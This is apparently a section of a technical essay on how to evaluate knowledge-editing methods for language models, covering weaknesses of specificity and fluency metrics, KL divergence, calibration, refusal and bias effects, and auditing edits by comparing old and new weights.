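In another test by Liu, Xu and colleagues, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have similar efficacy on CounterFact (97.4% and 95.6%) and nearly equal specificity (87.7% and 87.2%). But the KL divergence is 0.43 for MEMIT and 0.63 for AlphaEdit, so AlphaEdit changed the model's predictions more while writing slightly fewer facts.

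### Why ZsRE specificity barely moves

On ZsRE, the usual specificity score is even less informative. Liu, Xu and colleagues took 2,000 of its unrelated questions and had a language model check the unedited Llama's answers, only about 33% of which agreed with the listed ones. Yet under teacher forcing, Llama predicted 40.6% of answer tokens correctly on the questions it knew and 37.6% on those it didn't. Much of the score seems to come from tokens that are easy to guess from earlier parts of the answer. For example, "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

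A model can therefore change almost completely and keep its score. These are some of the results after 2,000 ZsRE edits:

| Editor | Specificity (teacher forcing) | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 0 | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 0.92 | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 2.19 | 13.8% |
| RLEdit | 36.7% | 3.51 | 1.7% |

RLEdit changed the most likely next token on more than 98% of the questions but lost less than two points of specificity. The other three editors raised specificity, more likely because 2,000 edits in the same format taught the model to begin with a short answer, as ZsRE expects, than because its unrelated knowledge improved.

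So the agreement score can also exaggerate the harm. If the model used to begin its answer with "The" and now begins with the name itself, its most likely first token has changed, but its knowledge may not have. KL divergence can exaggerate the harm too, because it counts every change in the predictions, wanted or not.

One of the two arguments Liu, Xu and colleagues give for their new scores is that the scores rank editors more consistently. They compared ten editors on both data sets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The existing specificity scores averaged 0.10, and the agreement scores with KL divergence averaged 0.82.

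Their other argument is that the new scores follow the strength of MEMIT's regularizer perfectly, while the old ones follow it less closely. This shows that the new scores are sensitive. But if agreeing with the editor's own penalty made a test good, the best test would have B proportional to A, and an editor passes that test by construction. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength doesn't uniquely determine how well an edit preserves other behavior.

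The choice of inputs still matters after the switch to KL divergence. For small edits, CrispEdit's curvature estimate approximates this divergence. Measuring the divergence on the Wikipedia text used to compute the estimate would test the approximation, but it would provide little evidence about how the model's behavior changes on conversations or code.

### Refusals, confidence and long texts

CounterFact and ZsRE don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so they could not have revealed the drop in XSTest scores that Suresh and Hariharan found after thousands of AlphaEdit edits.

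Testing for bias also requires its own prompts. A test could ask for the same job reference or medical advice for people who differ only in name or gender, and compare the gap between the answers before and after editing. Small shifts in opposite directions could widen this gap while barely affecting the average KL divergence. The divergence can also be large when the gap hasn't changed, because the edit shifted both answers in the same way.

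A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Editing can worsen calibration on the edited facts. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp drop in uncertainty on prompts about the edited fact and a much smaller drop on other prompts. The sharp drop occurs because the editor optimizes the new answer until the model is almost certain of it. A model might thus assign a higher probability to last week's edit than to facts that appeared thousands of times in its training data. Efficacy scores count this high probability as success, so a calibration test would have to compare the probabilities with how often the edited facts are right.

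A small change to a model is more likely to matter in a long text. Suppose an edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the model's choice at each token, independently of the others. A ten-token answer then stays the same 99% of the time, but a 1,000-token report stays the same only 37% of the time. Many of the changes will be harmless, such as a different synonym, but one wrong step can spoil a calculation or a program.

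The usual fluency score, which measures the entropy of the generated text, is a poor check on whether an edited model still writes coherently. Repetitive text has low entropy, but a jumble of varied words can score well. When Suresh and Hariharan edited Llama3-8B with AlphaEdit, its fluency score barely changed, from 568.7 to 569.5, even though the edited model's text was incoherent. The text-generation function in the released code is faulty, which may have affected both scores. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already called for tests of how editing affects longer discourse, and for red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make the model fail.

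A well-chosen benchmark can also miss rare damage by chance. If an edit ruins the model's answer to one question in 1,000, a random sample of 200 questions will contain none of the affected questions about 82% of the time.

### Comparing the old and new weights

An evaluator who has both the old and the new weights can use them to choose what to test. The difference between them is Δ, and the evaluator can calculate its size under metrics the editor never used. In the two-input example, the covariance edit is small under the isotropic and covariance metrics but about a hundred times as large under the Fisher metric, so the behavior to test is the kind the Fisher metric measures.

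With real models, the evaluator could compute a separate matrix B for program code, Hindi, refusals, long documents and so on. Raw costs aren't comparable between these texts, because some produce longer keys than others. Dividing by the size of the layer's original output solves this:

tr(ΔBΔᵀ) / tr(WBWᵀ).

If this ratio is 0.0001 for encyclopedia articles and 0.04 for Hindi text, the edit typically changes the layer's output by 1% on the articles and 20% on the Hindi text. Calculating the ratio doesn't require questions or correct answers. The ratio doesn't show whether later layers amplify or cancel the change, so the evaluator should then run both models on the affected texts and compare their predictions.

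Averages can still hide large changes on individual inputs. To find these, people can compute the size of Δx for every token in a large collection of text and sort the tokens from largest change to smallest. For the covariance edit in the two-input example, the rare input (0, 3) would come first. People could then read the texts at the top of the list and write tests for whatever they have in common.

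Such a search finds only effects at the edited layer, in texts that someone has collected. After the Louvre edit, it would correctly put the word "Louvre" at the top, but it would not put the later sentence about Obama there. To find that effect, the evaluator has to run both models on texts that mention the edited subjects and compare the predictions at every later token.

The update itself can help identify those subjects. In the formula for the smallest exact edit under the chosen metric, each row of Δ is a linear combination of the edited keys multiplied by A⁻¹. The rows from a batch of 100 edits therefore span at most 100 independent directions, which the subjects' keys determine. Sun and colleagues show that these directions can be used to identify the edited subjects from a list of candidates with high accuracy. An auditor could use this to check whether an update contains only the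 edits its developer declared.

The same traces create a privacy risk. If a company edits a model to remove someone's personal details, anyone with both versions may be able to work out whose details it removed. Sun and colleagues propose adding decoys to the update to hide the real subjects, and report that this barely affects the quality of the edits. But the decoys would also make it harder for an honest auditor to see what changed.
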